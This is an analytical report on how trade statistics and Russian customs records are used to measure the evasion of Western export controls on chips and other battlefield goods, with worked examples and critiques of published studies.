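Code 8542 31 covers processors and controllers, including those that share a chip with memory, amplifiers, timing circuits or other functions. Very different products fit that description:

- microcontrollers, which run washing machines and car windows
- the main processors of laptops and servers
- digital signal processors, used in radios, hearing aids and radar
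- the combined chips that run mobile phones
- graphics processors and the accelerators used to train AI models

If a country records $10 million of exports under this code, they could be five million microcontrollers at $2 each or 400 AI processors at $25,000 each.

American export law can treat chips under the same product code very differently. According to BIS, goods under the fifty codes range from EAR99, the label for goods not on its detailed control list, to 3A090, a category for advanced AI chips. A US company can usually send an EAR99 chip to Kazakhstan without a licence if it has no reason to think the chip will go on to Russia. The most advanced chips may need a licence for the same shipment, but both types would appear under 8542 31.

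Trade totals don't show whether a microcontroller ends up in a washing machine or a drone. An analyst can't solve this by ignoring simple chips. BIS gives priority to the nine codes in Tiers 1 and 2 because their goods have wide commercial uses and also turn up in Russian missiles and drones.

### Matching the law to customs codes

Export controls often define goods by technical performance, such as a chip's speed or the temperatures it can withstand, while customs codes classify goods by product type. Tracing a controlled good therefore starts with matching its export-control definition to a customs code. The CHP list does this for fifty codes, but the UK government (2023) warns that the list does not cover all British trade sanctions.

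American officials have also written customs codes into the law. In June 2024, BIS (2024) added 522 six-digit codes to its list of industrial goods that need a licence for export to Russia or Belarus. For these exports, the legal list and the trade statistics therefore cover the same goods.

European bans are harder to match because many cover only part of a six-digit code. The EU also often let exporters complete existing contracts, sometimes into the following year, as Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024) note in *Decision to leave*. Some sales made after a ban took effect were therefore lawful even though the ban covered the product.

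Suppose a country exports $10 million of goods to Russia each month under one code, and a new ban covers $3 million of them. If every exporter obeys, the total drops to $7 million. An analyst who treats the whole code as banned would conclude that 70% of the banned trade had survived, when none had. Counting a code as sanctioned only if the ban covers all of it avoids this mistake, but puts the $3 million of banned goods in the unsanctioned comparison group.

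Partial bans also distort average prices. Suppose the $3 million consisted of 1,000 advanced devices at $3,000 each, and the other $7 million of 70,000 simple ones at $100 each. The average price would fall by 29%, from $141 before the ban to $100 after it, even if no seller changed a price.

The next step is to adjust for the 2022 revision of the Harmonized System. *Monitoring the Impact of Sanctions on the Russian Economy* (Astrov, Teti and colleagues, 2024) converts all its data to the 2017 version. This is fairly simple for aircraft parts, since most of the goods now under 8807 30 were under 8803 30. It is much harder for 8541 49, which covers light-sensitive semiconductor devices other than solar cells. The 2017 version had a single code for these devices, solar panels and light-emitting diodes, so the analyst must either include a large trade in solar panels or drop a product that is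 on the CHP list.

### Following a code through a hub

Once the codes match, the analyst compares coalition exports to a possible hub with the hub's exports of the same goods to Russia. Atradius did this for the whole CHP list. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Hub | From the coalition, 2021 | From the coalition, 2023 | To Russia, 2021 | To Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan | 376 | 867 | 69 | 402 |
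| Turkey | 3,300 | 5,200 | 35 | 253 |
| China and Hong Kong | 93,000 | 80,000 | 4,900 | 6,100 |

The five smaller economies' sales to Russia rose by $333 million, about two thirds of the $491 million increase in their purchases from the coalition, as we would expect if local firms were passing on many of the goods. These economies' exports of integrated circuits to Russia rose from less than $1 million to $43 million. Turkey's sales to Russia rose by only about a ninth as much as its purchases from the coalition, so Turkish industry and other customers could account for most of the extra goods. China and Hong Kong bought less from the coalition and sold more to Russia, so the Western share of those sales is unknown.

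Even for the clearer pattern, the Norwegian Helsinki Committee advises analysts to check that a neighbour's extra Western imports weren't replacing goods it used to buy from non-Western countries. For Turkey and the UAE, it also recommends comparing the extra imports with the change in exports to Russia, because some Western goods sent to those two countries continue to war zones in the Middle East.

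Quantities make the comparison more convincing, since mark-ups don't affect them. In *Working Around Sanctions*, a study for the French research institute CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) looked for products that a country had started to re-export. They counted a product if the country's exports of it to Russia had risen by more than half and exceeded, by volume, a quarter of the country's imports of it from sanctioning countries. Armenia's imports of radio navigation equipment (8526 91) from those countries rose together with its exports to Russia, although each was under two tonnes a year. The rule can still misclassify local production as re-exports if a factory imports foreign goods and sells its own under the same code.

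Traders may also declare a listed product under a different code. The CHP list includes ball bearings, tapered and spherical roller bearings, and other cylindrical roller bearings, but not needle roller bearings (8482 40). If exports of cylindrical bearings to Kazakhstan fell by 50 tonnes when they joined the list, and exports of needle bearings rose by 50 tonnes in the same months, relabelling would be a good explanation, especially if the price per kilogram of the "needle" bearings had moved towards that of cylindrical ones. Chips are harder to relabel this way because the list covers all four codes for complete integrated circuits. Atradius describes the evidence for relabelling in general as not very strong, which agrees with the statistical test by Chupilkin and colleagues.

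### Prices as a second signal

If Russian buyers have trouble getting a product, sellers can charge them more. A rise in the unit value of exports to Russia, relative to the unit value of the same product exported elsewhere, may therefore show that controls are working even when goods still arrive.

Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that unit prices of sanctioned goods sold to Russia rose, often drastically, even when the exporting country had not imposed sanctions. They compared sanctioned with unsanctioned goods from all countries, then looked separately at China and Turkey. For some exporting countries, prices of unsanctioned goods rose too, so part of the increase probably came from wider problems with payment and transport.

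Press reports differ on what Emlinger and Lefebvre compared in their result for China. The Moscow Times contrasts an 87% rise in the prices of controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia with a 9% rise for similar goods sold to other countries. Fortune (2025) gives the 9% as the price rise for sanctioned goods exported by other countries. The first comparison would show that Chinese sellers singled out Russia, and the second that China raised its prices more than other exporters did. The Moscow Times version is more plausible, since Emlinger and Lefebvre found large price increases by several of Russia's other suppliers, including India and Turkey.

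Average prices can also fall while each supplier is charging more, if buyers switch to cheaper suppliers. A Russian firm that replaces a German machine with a cheaper Chinese one lowers the average unit value, even if the Chinese maker has doubled its price. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculate that in 2021 Russia paid 78% more for goods from countries that later joined the sanctions than for the same types of product from elsewhere.

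Emlinger and Lefebvre separated the two effects by holding the pre-war mix of products and suppliers constant. With that mix fixed, prices rose by more than 50% during 2022, then settled about 20% above their level at the end of 2021. The index based on Russia's actual purchases rose by only 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022.

Emlinger and Lefebvre also had Russian import declarations up to June 2024, so they could compare prices at export with prices on arrival in Russia. For CHP goods from countries that had not sanctioned Russia, prices on arrival rose by 122% relative to prices for other buyers, while prices in the exporters' records rose by about 45%. They attribute the difference to transport and insurance, which by their measure became 53% more expensive relative to the goods.

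This is a surprisingly large increase for small, valuable goods such as chips. The same difference would appear if a middleman bought at the exporter's declared price and invoiced the Russian importer at a higher one, or if the exporter understated the price to customs. In either case, exporters' records would leave out a large part of what Russian buyers pay.

### Two premiums in the KSE data

The KSE Institute's tracker of July 2026 relies on exporters' records. For each CHP code and month, Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate a price per item for Russia and for other buyers:

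premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price others pay) − 1

A premium of 0% means that the prices are equal, and one of 300% means that Russia pays four times as much.

Trade records contain many implausible prices, for example because a clerk entered the number of boxes instead of the number of items. Risinger and Hilgenstock therefore cap prices at the 90th percentile of world prices for the month. If 90 percent of the recorded prices for a bearing are $20 or less, a price of $2,000 is reduced to $20. The cap also lowers genuine high prices, including any that Russia paid because of sanctions, and it doesn't correct prices that are wrongly low.

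The study then averages the premiums across products, giving more weight to those traded in larger quantities. This prevents a few expensive machines from dominating the result, but millions of cheap components can dominate it instead. The study uses only records with item counts, though the results are largely similar when weights in kilograms replace missing counts. It describes the trends without testing their statistical significance or cause.

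In 2021, Russia was already paying China more than China's other customers did. Apart from a brief spike when sanctions began, this premium did not rise until 2023, when it quickly doubled as Chinese sales grew strongly. It reached about 300% in 2025. But Russia's premium over the world price, across all its suppliers, stayed below 50% for most of the war and declined in 2025, according to KSE's summary, *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (2026).

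These results differ, even though China supplies about three quarters of Russia's reported CHP imports, because they compare Russia with different buyers. Suppose China sells a component to most customers for $1 and to Russia for $4, a premium of 300%. The average world price is $3, because many buyers choose more expensive European or Japanese versions. If Russia buys 80 components from China at $4 and 20 from other suppliers at $3, it pays $3.80 on average, which is 27% above the world price.

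In the real data, Russia's other suppliers lowered the average further. They sold Tier 2 goods to Russia below the world price and Tier 3.A goods only slightly above it. These two tiers have the most trade by value.

The 300% includes whatever premium Russia paid before the war, so it does not measure how much sanctions raised prices. If the pre-war premium was 100%, Russia's price relative to other customers' would have doubled, not quadrupled. The BOFIT figures reported by The Moscow Times, a rise of 87% for Russia and 9% for others, imply a smaller relative increase of about 72% (1.87 ÷ 1.09). BOFIT covered different goods and stopped at 2024, but a large pre-war premium may account for much of the difference.

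### What a high price can mean

Scarcity is a convincing explanation for the premium Russia pays on machine tools. Before the invasion, coalition countries supplied the vast majority of Russia's computer-controlled machines, and Russia paid only a modest premium for Chinese ones. The premium rose quickly when Russia turned to Chinese makers in 2022–2023 and was near 300% in 2025. Risinger and Hilgenstock argue that Russia has almost no alternative and buys too little to bargain.

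Chips fit this explanation less well. Russia paid the smallest premiums over China's other customers for Tiers 1 and 2, although BIS applies its most comprehensive controls to them. One likely reason is that much of the chip trade is missing from the records. KSE's October 2026 comparison with import transactions suggests that $6–7 billion of Chinese exports, almost all of it in Tier 1, may not appear in the official figures. The premiums are calculated only from chips that Chinese exporters reported selling to Russia, which may be the least sensitive and easiest to buy.

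Russian import records show much larger price increases than exporters' records do. Atradius cites research by Bilousova and colleagues, which found that chips from two American makers, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, cost 2.2 and 2.6 times as much in 2023 as in 2021. A low premium in the exporters' records is therefore weak evidence that Russia can buy chips easily.

Sellers may also charge more to cover the risk of punishment. If so, prices should have risen after the United States threatened foreign banks in December 2023, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate increase in the Chinese premium. Some sellers may have stopped dealing with Russia instead of raising their prices, and the sales they refused would not appear in the records.

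Small orders could explain part of the prewar premium, since a buyer of 500 bearings usually pays more per bearing than a buyer of 500,000. KSE's benchmark combines all of China's other customers, including very large ones. An analyst could test this explanation by comparing Russia with other countries that buy similar amounts from China.

Russia may also be buying better goods under the same code. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that expensive products made up less than 30% of Serbia's exports to Russia in 2021 and almost twice that share in 2023. The share of expensive goods in Serbia's imports from sanctioning countries did not rise comparably, so they think Serbian exporters raised their margins. But they classify products as expensive by unit value, which makes it hard to tell a better product from a larger mark-up.

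Their wider argument that margins, not re-exports, caused the price rise is also less well supported for CHP goods than for trade in general. Across all products, prices rose by about 5% for goods they classed as re-exported and 27% for others. For CHP goods, the estimated increase was at least as large for re-exports as for other goods, though the estimate is very imprecise.

Brand names allow a closer comparison. Chupilkin and colleagues compared Western and non-Western brands of the same product in Russian import records. After sanctions, unit values for Western brands rose by an extra 25% on average relative to non-Western brands, and by more for dual-use goods. A general shortage can't easily explain this, because it would have raised prices for both groups. But Russian buyers could have switched to more advanced models within a Western brand, which would also raise unit values.

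### Telling value from quantity

A change in the value of trade combines changes in price and quantity. According to The Moscow Times, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell by 13%. The average price per unit therefore about doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.02). An analyst who looked only at value would mistake this price increase for a large increase in supply.

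Analysts can also overestimate a fall in quantity by assuming that prices rose. Atradius found that recorded exports of common high priority (CHP) goods to Russia fell by a third, from $10.8 billion in 2021 to $7.2 billion in 2023, and argues that the quantity must have fallen even more because Russia was paying mark-ups. If average prices rose by 50%, the quantity fell by 56%. But if Russia switched to cheaper versions and the average price fell by 30%, the quantity fell by only 5%.

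Russian declarations make the controls look less effective than partners' export data do. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculate that by 2023 non-sanctioning countries had fully replaced the lost supplies of 73% of CHP products. The calculation excludes Kazakhstan and Belarus because of poor data.

Even accurately counted items may not be equally useful. Astrov and colleagues estimate that in 2023 Russia obtained between 60% and 170% of its 2021 supply of CHP goods, depending on how much worse the new goods were. The true figure is near the top of the range if cheaper components work about as well as the Western ones they replaced. Engineers would need to test the components to narrow the range, because customs records don't include performance data such as how long a bearing lasts in a tank.

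## Records of individual shipments to Russia

A Russian importer's customs declaration has fields for the brand and the country of origin, so it often shows whether a processor sold to Russia from Hong Kong came from Texas or Shenzhen. Hong Kong's export totals don't show this. Chupilkin and colleagues used these declarations to study trade in Western brands. They count about 12 million import records for 2022 from more than 74,000 importing firms.

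The record below is invented. It describes network switches like those on the Frankfurt pallet, but imported openly by a Russian company.

| Field | Entry | In national totals? |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | A trading company in Hong Kong | No |
| Buyer | A wholesaler in Novosibirsk, with its tax number | No |
| Product code | 8517 62, plus four more digits | First six digits |
| Description | 48-port network switch, with model number | No |
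| Trademark | An American brand | No |
| Country of origin | Malaysia | Usually only one |
| Country of dispatch | United Arab Emirates | of these two |
| Value, weight, currency | $200,000, 900 kg, invoiced in yuan | Value and weight, added up |

The shipment record has no field for the maker's headquarters, so an analyst has to look up who owns the trademark, in this case a company in the United States. The switches may never have been in the country. A Malaysian factory made them, a Hong Kong company sold them, and they were shipped to Russia from a warehouse in Dubai. American export statistics would not include this trade, so comparing them with another country's import statistics would reveal no discrepancy.

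Importers don't fill in every field. Chupilkin and colleagues found no trademark for about 35% of imports, though many goods, such as farm products, have none. Nearly all records include a weight, but only 42.6% include the number of items. Importers also write brand names inconsistently, so "BMW" and "BMW AG" count as two brands until someone merges them.

### Where the records come from

Researchers generally get these declarations from commercial suppliers. Bjoertvedt (2025), in *Western goods and companies in Chinese exports to Russia*, a report by the Norwegian consultancy Corisk, says that Russian import data depend on third parties to collect them. A researcher therefore can't ask Russian customs why a month is missing, or compare a suspicious entry with the original form. Files also differ in how they count shipments. Bjoertvedt reports 322 million import shipments from China between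 January 2019 and July 2024, about 58 million a year, which is several times Chupilkin and colleagues' figure for all countries outside the EAEU. One file may split a declaration into many more entries than the other.

The main check on these records is to compare their total with a source that doesn't depend on the data supplier. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trade Sanctions* that their totals almost exactly matched Russia's official import statistics until Russia stopped publishing them. The totals also stayed close to partner countries' recorded exports, apart from a steady difference that freight and insurance probably explain.

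Bjoertvedt found gaps in the Russian records of imports from China and Hong Kong in autumn 2021, in autumn 2023 and from May 2024, when the records were becoming much less complete. Bjoertvedt's report scales the Russian figures up to match Chinese exports. This raised the figures for mainland China by an average of 55%, or about 17% without the last three months.

Comparing totals can reveal missing records but not false entries. If an importer writes "China" as the origin of an American-made chip, or names a front company as the buyer, the total stays the same. Egorov and colleagues point out that importers declared many goods as made in sanctioning countries despite having a strong reason to hide it, which makes the origin field more credible. Because of that incentive, any errors in the field probably make the estimate of Western-made imports too low. The trademark field could make the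 estimate too high, since a counterfeit chip bearing an American maker's name would count as American.

### Headquarters, factory, seller and warehouse

In January 2024 the KSE Institute used shipment records to measure Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", the goods under the 45 codes then on the CHP list. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) found that Russia had imported $8.77 billion of them in the first ten months of 2023, which it described as 10% below the level before sanctions.

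The percentage doesn't quite match the total. It is based on a monthly average of $932 million, which would total $9.32 billion over ten months. That average matches the period from August 2022 to October 2023, which includes high imports in late 2022. For 2023 alone, the average was $877 million, about 15% below the pre-war average of $1.04 billion. But the pre-war average is high because Russian buyers stockpiled in the last quarter of 2021, when imports reached $1.59 billion a month. Without that quarter, it drops to about $890 million, and imports in 2023 had nearly returned to that level.

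FREE Policy Briefs' *Using the Financial System to Enforce Export Controls* summarises a later Bruegel paper that puts imports for all of 2023 at $12.5 billion, 2% below the pre-war level. If both this total and the earlier one were complete, Russia would have imported $3.7 billion in November and December, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. The later study probably had records that the first one lacked.

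Atradius counted $7.2 billion of common high-priority (CHP) exports to Russia in partner countries' records for 2023, over $5 billion less than the imports in Russian records. Freight and middlemen's margins account for part of the difference. Much of the rest could be goods that suppliers had declared as exports to other countries.

The coalition's share of the $8.77 billion depends heavily on which country one looks at. The table gives shares by value, taken from Bilousova and colleagues.

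| | Sanctions coalition | Mainland China | Elsewhere or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's headquarters | 43.9% | 41.0% | 15.1% |
| Place of production | 20.9% | 63.1% | 16.0% |
| Final seller | 9.7% | 38.0% | 52.3% |
| Place of dispatch | 4.8% | 53.2% | 42.0% |

The 43.9% figure is a minimum, because the study could not assign a headquarters to 8% of the goods. Hong Kong traders made 30.9% of the sales, but Hong Kong accounted for 22.7% of the dispatches. Mainland China had a larger share of dispatches than of sales, so some Hong Kong traders were probably selling goods that left from the mainland.

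Coalition customs officers could have stopped the 4.8% as it left for Russia, though exemptions made some of that trade legal. At least another 16% was made in coalition factories but shipped to Russia from a third country. These goods had earlier left the coalition for another destination, and mirror statistics can help find them. A larger share, $2.02 billion or 23%, came from factories in third countries that produced for coalition companies, with about two thirds of it from China. Much of this may never have entered the coalition, in which case there is no coalition export record to compare.

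### From a Western brand to a Russian buyer

Chips from the American company Analog Devices followed such a route. Ukrainian investigators attribute 14% of the foreign components they have identified in Russian weapons to the company. According to Bilousova and colleagues, American factories make only 8% of its products, while factories in China, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand make 75%.

One of the most important sellers to Russia was Tordan Industry, a Hong Kong company. In the first ten months of 2023 it sold $16.5 million of chips from the American makers Analog Devices and Texas Instruments. Bilousova and colleagues treat Tordan as an example of a shell company. They found that it shared an address with a Russian company that helps Russian businesses operate in Hong Kong and offers services to nominal owners. A shared address is weak evidence by itself, since business-service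 firms often have many unrelated clients, but the US, the EU and Switzerland had all sanctioned Tordan.

Russian companies with established links to the military industry bought at least 18% of the Analog Devices products imported into Russia in 2023. This share covers all sellers, so it doesn't show who bought Tordan's chips.

Journalismfund's *Brands without visas* analysed customs data on more than $220 million of trade and found Apple, Lego, Dyson and other Western brands going to a company called Smart Import. Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank, controls the company and was itself under American, British and EU sanctions. Smart Import appeared in April 2022 to bring back goods whose makers had left the Russian market. Its supplies came through Hong Kong, the UAE, Serbia, Lithuania and Uzbekistan.

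Chupilkin and colleagues describe a change in who sold one major American electronics brand, which they don't name, to Russia. Before 2022 a trading company in Ireland handled virtually all of the brand's exports to Russia, although the goods were made in China, India or Vietnam. After March 2022 sales from Ireland and Britain almost disappeared. Traders in Hong Kong, the UAE, Turkey, China, Serbia and Uzbekistan took over, and imports returned to about their earlier level. The number of products fell from around 60 to about 10, including phones and computers, then recovered to more than 40 by the end of the year. An analyst who looked only at the country of origin could have missed the change, because the goods were still made in the same countries.

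### How much of the lost trade came back

Egorov and colleagues examined how far such routes made up for the bans in general. They combined Russian import records with a list, compiled largely by hand, of which products each country had banned and when. The list covers 35 countries and around 6,000 ten-digit product codes, or about 72,000 combinations of product and country, which accounted for 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value.

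The difference-in-differences method works like the earlier comparison of exports to Russia's neighbours, but uses Russia's own imports. If Germany bans sales of bearings to Russia and Brazil does not, the regression compares Russia's imports of German bearings with its imports of Brazilian ones, which removes the effect of changes in Russia's demand for bearings. It also compares imports of German bearings with imports of German goods that nobody has banned, such as medicines, which removes the effect of Germany's general difficulty in trading with Russia.

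For this comparison, Egorov and colleagues exclude sanctioned products from China, Turkey and eight other economies that remained friendly to Russia. If Russian buyers switched from German to Turkish bearings, for instance, comparing the two would exaggerate the fall in imports of German bearings.

On average, imports of banned product–country combinations fell by 55% relative to other combinations. The fall was 32% in the second quarter of 2022 and reached 72% by the end of 2023. Before the invasion, the two groups had followed the same trend. A second estimate, using the date of each ban, gave an average fall of 59%. Some of the remaining trade was legal, because governments often banned only part of a ten-digit product code or allowed exemptions.

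Imports of sanctioned products from the friendly countries rose by an extra 138%. Customs declarations give both the country of shipment and the country of origin, so Egorov and colleagues could separate rerouting from substitution. For example, a German-made bearing that arrives from Turkey is rerouted, while a Turkish-made one is a substitute. Rerouting accounted for almost all of the extra rise, and goods made in sanctioning countries made up about two thirds of the rise.

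Russia's imports of sanctioned products from all countries fell by 27% relative to other products in the same broad category. The same calculation with partner countries' export data gave a larger fall, as one would expect if exporters had declared some of the goods for other destinations.

Egorov and colleagues conclude that rerouting offset about half of the loss, apparently by comparing the 27% with the 55%, but the two percentages have different bases. If banned supplies had made up half of a product's imports, a 55% fall in them would have cut the total by about 27% without any rerouting. The records of origin are better evidence of rerouting. The 27% does show that new supplies, whatever their source, did not fully replace the old ones.

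The 27% figure is compatible with the near-recovery of trade in battlefield goods by 2023. It is an average over thousands of products, many of little military use, and Russia had the strongest reason to keep buying what its weapons factories needed. The regression also compares sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones, while the KSE study compares battlefield goods with their own earlier levels.

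Egorov and colleagues used the buyer's tax number to trace the effect in company accounts. Firms that had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war lost about 14% of their revenue relative to other firms, and about 20% in science and technology. The value of their government contracts fell by 31%. These losses would be hard to explain if smugglers had replaced the missing goods outside the customs records. However, the bans may not account for the whole decline, because firms that relied on Western suppliers may also have lost Western customers or technical support.

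### Counting by brand or by origin

Chupilkin and colleagues sorted the same kind of records by trademark. They classed a trademark as Western if traders in sanctioning countries had handled more than half of its sales to Russia in 2016–2021, then checked the largest trademarks against ownership information. They corrected only 39, which accounted for 2.2% of the trade they checked. The corrections included Land Rover, which they had first classed as Western, and Kia, which they had first classed as neutral.

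The table compares March–December 2021 with the same months of 2023, in billions of dollars.

| | Dual-use, 2021 | Dual-use, 2023 | Industrial, 2021 | Industrial, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western brands from sellers in sanctioning countries | 62.2 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| Western brands from sellers in neutral countries | 2.7 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Neutral brands and unbranded goods | 41.1 | 51.9 | 8.5 | 13.5 |

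For both dual-use and industrial goods, the rise in sales of Western brands through neutral countries equalled about a fifth of the lost direct trade. Neutral brands offset another 23% of the loss for dual-use goods and 39% for industrial goods. Almost a quarter of imports under Western trademarks after the invasion came through a combination of product, brand and exporting country that had not appeared in the records before.

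By this count, switching to other brands replaced at least as much trade as rerouting did, whereas Egorov and colleagues found little substitution. The disagreement probably comes from the methods. The dollar amounts in the table include the general growth of China's sales to Russia, while Egorov and colleagues remove growth that sanctioned and unsanctioned Chinese goods had in common. Their regression also weights small and large trades equally. The definitions can't explain the disagreement, because Egorov and colleagues count by origin, which should find more substitution than counting by brand. For example, an American phone that goes straight from a Chinese factory to Russia is a substitute by origin but may be rerouted trade by brand.

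The two studies also differ on prices. Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in the value per kilogram of sanctioned products, while Chupilkin and colleagues found that Western brands had become about 25% more expensive relative to other brands. Both can be true if Russian buyers paid more for the Western goods they still bought and replaced others with cheaper versions.

Bjoertvedt counts Western goods that Russia imported from China and Hong Kong, including goods not under sanctions, both by where they were made and by whether a Western company made them. From April 2022 to July 2024, the imports made in Western countries, which in this report include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, came to $9.22 billion. Those made by Western companies anywhere in the world came to $23.69 billion.

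Imports of goods made in the West rose from an average of $255 million a month before sanctions to more than $300 million in the first two years after them. But imports of goods made by Western companies fell from $996 million a month to $624 million in the year to July 2024. Imports of American and Taiwanese companies' goods fell by almost two thirds, while those of European companies' goods held steady. A government would think its controls were failing on this route if it looked at where the goods were made, but starting to work if it looked at which companies made them.

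The fall in imports from Western companies is uncertain because the last year includes the months with the most missing records. Bjoertvedt scales up recorded imports of every kind of good by the same factor, which assumes that the missing records have the same mix of goods as the rest. If records of American chips were more likely to be missing than records of clothing, the fall was smaller than estimated.

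Ito (2026), *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, a paper for the Japanese research institute RIETI, looked for Western components reaching Russia through third countries, using national totals from UN Comtrade for 2019–2024 rather than records of individual shipments. EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by 73% relative to other trade, and those of high-priority goods by 93%. Exports of sanctioned goods to Russia from the Caspian countries (Azerbaijan, Iran and Kazakhstan) rose by 63%. Ito also tested whether countries that imported a product from the EU exported the same product to Russia, and found only "limited evidence" of this. Larger sales by China, India and Turkey did more to undermine the embargo.

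Ito's result is compatible with the large amount of rerouting in the shipment records because the test covers only goods that leave the EU for China, India, Turkey or the Caspian countries. It would miss an Analog Devices chip made in Malaysia and sold by a Hong Kong trader.

### What the maker knew, and where the goods went

A customs declaration names the last seller before the border, not the manufacturer's customer. Bilousova and colleagues say that up to five intermediaries may handle controlled goods on their way to Russia. The Russian record would be the same whether a chip maker had sold lawfully to a distributor in Malaysia and known nothing of the later sales, or had ignored repeated warnings about that distributor.

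Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Wearing Prada* that imports fell more for companies that had announced they were reducing or ending sales to Russia than for companies that had not. The fall extended to goods that no government had banned, so many of these companies seem to have done as they said.

Middlemen undid part of this. In the earlier trademark study, neutral sellers' share of imports rose by an extra 44 percentage points for brands whose owners had withdrawn completely, and by an extra 21 points for those whose owners were "buying time". Prices also rose most for the brands that had withdrawn. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest that brand owners may have known something about the indirect trade. But prices would also have risen if middlemen had more trouble getting goods from companies that refused to supply Russia.

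Shipping records from neutral countries are similarly ambiguous. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used bills of lading, the documents carriers issue for cargo. It found that companies headquartered in sanctioning countries reduced their exports of sanctioned products from neutral countries to Russia, while local companies increased theirs. The same multinationals also sold more to countries friendly to Russia. Li and colleagues interpret this pattern as a mixture of compliance and evasion, but the sales to friendly countries could have met ordinary local demand. An investigator would need a company's contracts, correspondence or warnings from its bank to show that it knew where its goods were going.

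Customs officers in the exporting country have a harder task because they must decide which shipments to inspect before any Russian import record exists. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung 2026), a satellite study of Russian ports, cites *Red Flags at the Border*, a 2026 EBRD working paper on detecting sanctions evasion with machine learning. The usefulness of any such system depends on how often it flags legal shipments. If 100 of 10,000 exports were going to Russia illegally, and a program flagged 80 of them along with 5% of the legal ones, it would flag 575 shipments, 495 of them legal. Inspectors would open about six legal shipments for every illegal one they found.

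The Russian importer may also be another middleman. Bilousova and colleagues found that military manufacturers generally don't appear as buyers, although some importers have links to the military industry. The 18% of Analog Devices products that went to importers with these links is therefore a minimum estimate of the share that reached the military industry. The rest could have gone to hospitals, car factories or missile plants.

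A product's place on the CHP list also does not show how it was used. Bilousova and colleagues left some mostly civilian CHP goods, such as smartphones, off a second list of "critical components". Coalition companies made 95% of the roughly 2,800 foreign parts that Ukraine had identified in Russian weapons, but only about 44% of the battlefield goods that Russia imported in 2023. This difference may mean that much of the Chinese share of imports went to civilian users, but weapons makers may also have been using up Western parts bought before the war.

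Egorov and colleagues could trace some goods after import using Russian Railways' records, which list the sender, recipient, product and weight of freight moved by rail within Russia. These records might show which factory received a wagonload of bearings, but they don't cover goods that leave the importer's warehouse by road, as a box of chips can.

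## Missing, late and altered records

In October 2026 the KSE Institute compared trading partners' recorded exports to Russia with records of individual import transactions. The two sources moved in opposite directions for Hong Kong. Its recorded exports of CHP goods to Russia have more than halved since the full-scale invasion began, but KSE estimates that the true volume may have roughly doubled.

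If both figures were 100 before the invasion, the recorded one is now below 50 and the estimated one is about 200, at least four times as high. This roughly agrees with KSE's result for Tiers 1, 2 and 3.A, which cover chips, wireless equipment and other electronic components. In these tiers, the volumes estimated from import transactions are three to four times as large as the recorded exports.

KSE puts the possible gap at $5–6 billion for Hong Kong, $6–7 billion for China and less than $1 billion for the sanctions coalition. These sums almost certainly cover more than one year. If they covered only 2023, adding them to the $7.2 billion of exports that Atradius counted for that year would give at least $18 billion, far more than the $12.5 billion of imports in Russian records.

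### From a large fall to a possible recovery

The comparison resembles a mirror gap but uses individual import entries instead of the national statistics that Russia no longer publishes. For each supplier and product, an analyst adds up the import entries and subtracts the exports the supplier recorded. KSE also combined the two sources to estimate Russia's total imports. The table compares the new estimates with those from exporters' records, which KSE's earlier trackers relied on.

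| | Exporters' records | With import transactions added |
|---|---|---|
| Total CHP imports | Down by more than half for an extended period | Perhaps at or above the pre-war level in 2023, then lower in 2024 |
| Hong Kong's sales to Russia | Down by more than half | Perhaps doubled |
| China's share | Over 75% | 50–70%, depending on the month |
| Growth by tier | Only machine tools (4.B) increased | Only chips (Tier 1) stayed consistently above the pre-war level |

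Earlier findings made the change less surprising. Risinger and colleagues had warned in April that exporters' records almost certainly missed some of the trade, and that China and Hong Kong seemed to be important sources of the problem. KSE's January 2024 study had found only a small fall in 2023. According to the news site UBN, KSE also calculated that Russia's imports of military components in nine months of 2023 were only 9.1% below their pre-invasion level. These results don't independently confirm one another, because they probably all depend on similar Russian customs files.

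Some of the April conclusions now look doubtful. Risinger and colleagues wrote that Hong Kong's relative importance had not meaningfully increased during the war, and that Russia could not easily buy Western products there. They also found that Russia was struggling to replace its Western supplies of Tier 1 chips. If the October estimate is right, Russia was more successful at obtaining these chips than any other group of goods on the list, although they are the goods Western governments most want to keep from it. The finding that the coalition's direct sales collapsed still stands, because the possible gap in the coalition's own records is small.

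China's share drops in the new estimate even though more of the unrecorded trade came from China than from Hong Kong. Suppose exporters recorded $20 billion of sales to Russia over several years, with $15 billion from China, $2 billion from Hong Kong and $3 billion from everyone else. Adding roughly KSE's gaps ($6.5 billion for China, $5.5 billion for Hong Kong and $0.5 billion for the coalition) brings the total to $32.5 billion. China's share falls from 75% to 66%, while Hong Kong's rises from 10% to 23%.

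### What could make the estimate too high

The most important doubt concerns prices, because import values include freight, insurance and any middlemen's profits. Risinger and colleagues say that normal freight and insurance costs can't explain the gap, but the cost of getting goods to Russia has not been normal since 2022. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices of CHP goods on arrival rose by about 53% relative to prices in exporters' records.

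In totals from the studies already discussed, higher costs and margins could account for the whole rise in the ratio of Russia's recorded imports to its partners' recorded exports, even if no goods went unrecorded. Before the war, Russian records showed about $12.8 billion of battlefield imports a year, roughly 18% more than the $10.8 billion that Atradius found in partners' export records for 2021. In 2023 the Russian figure was 74% higher than the partners' figure. The ratio had thus risen by about 47%, less than the 53% rise in arrival prices relative to export prices. The comparison is rough because the studies used somewhat different product lists.

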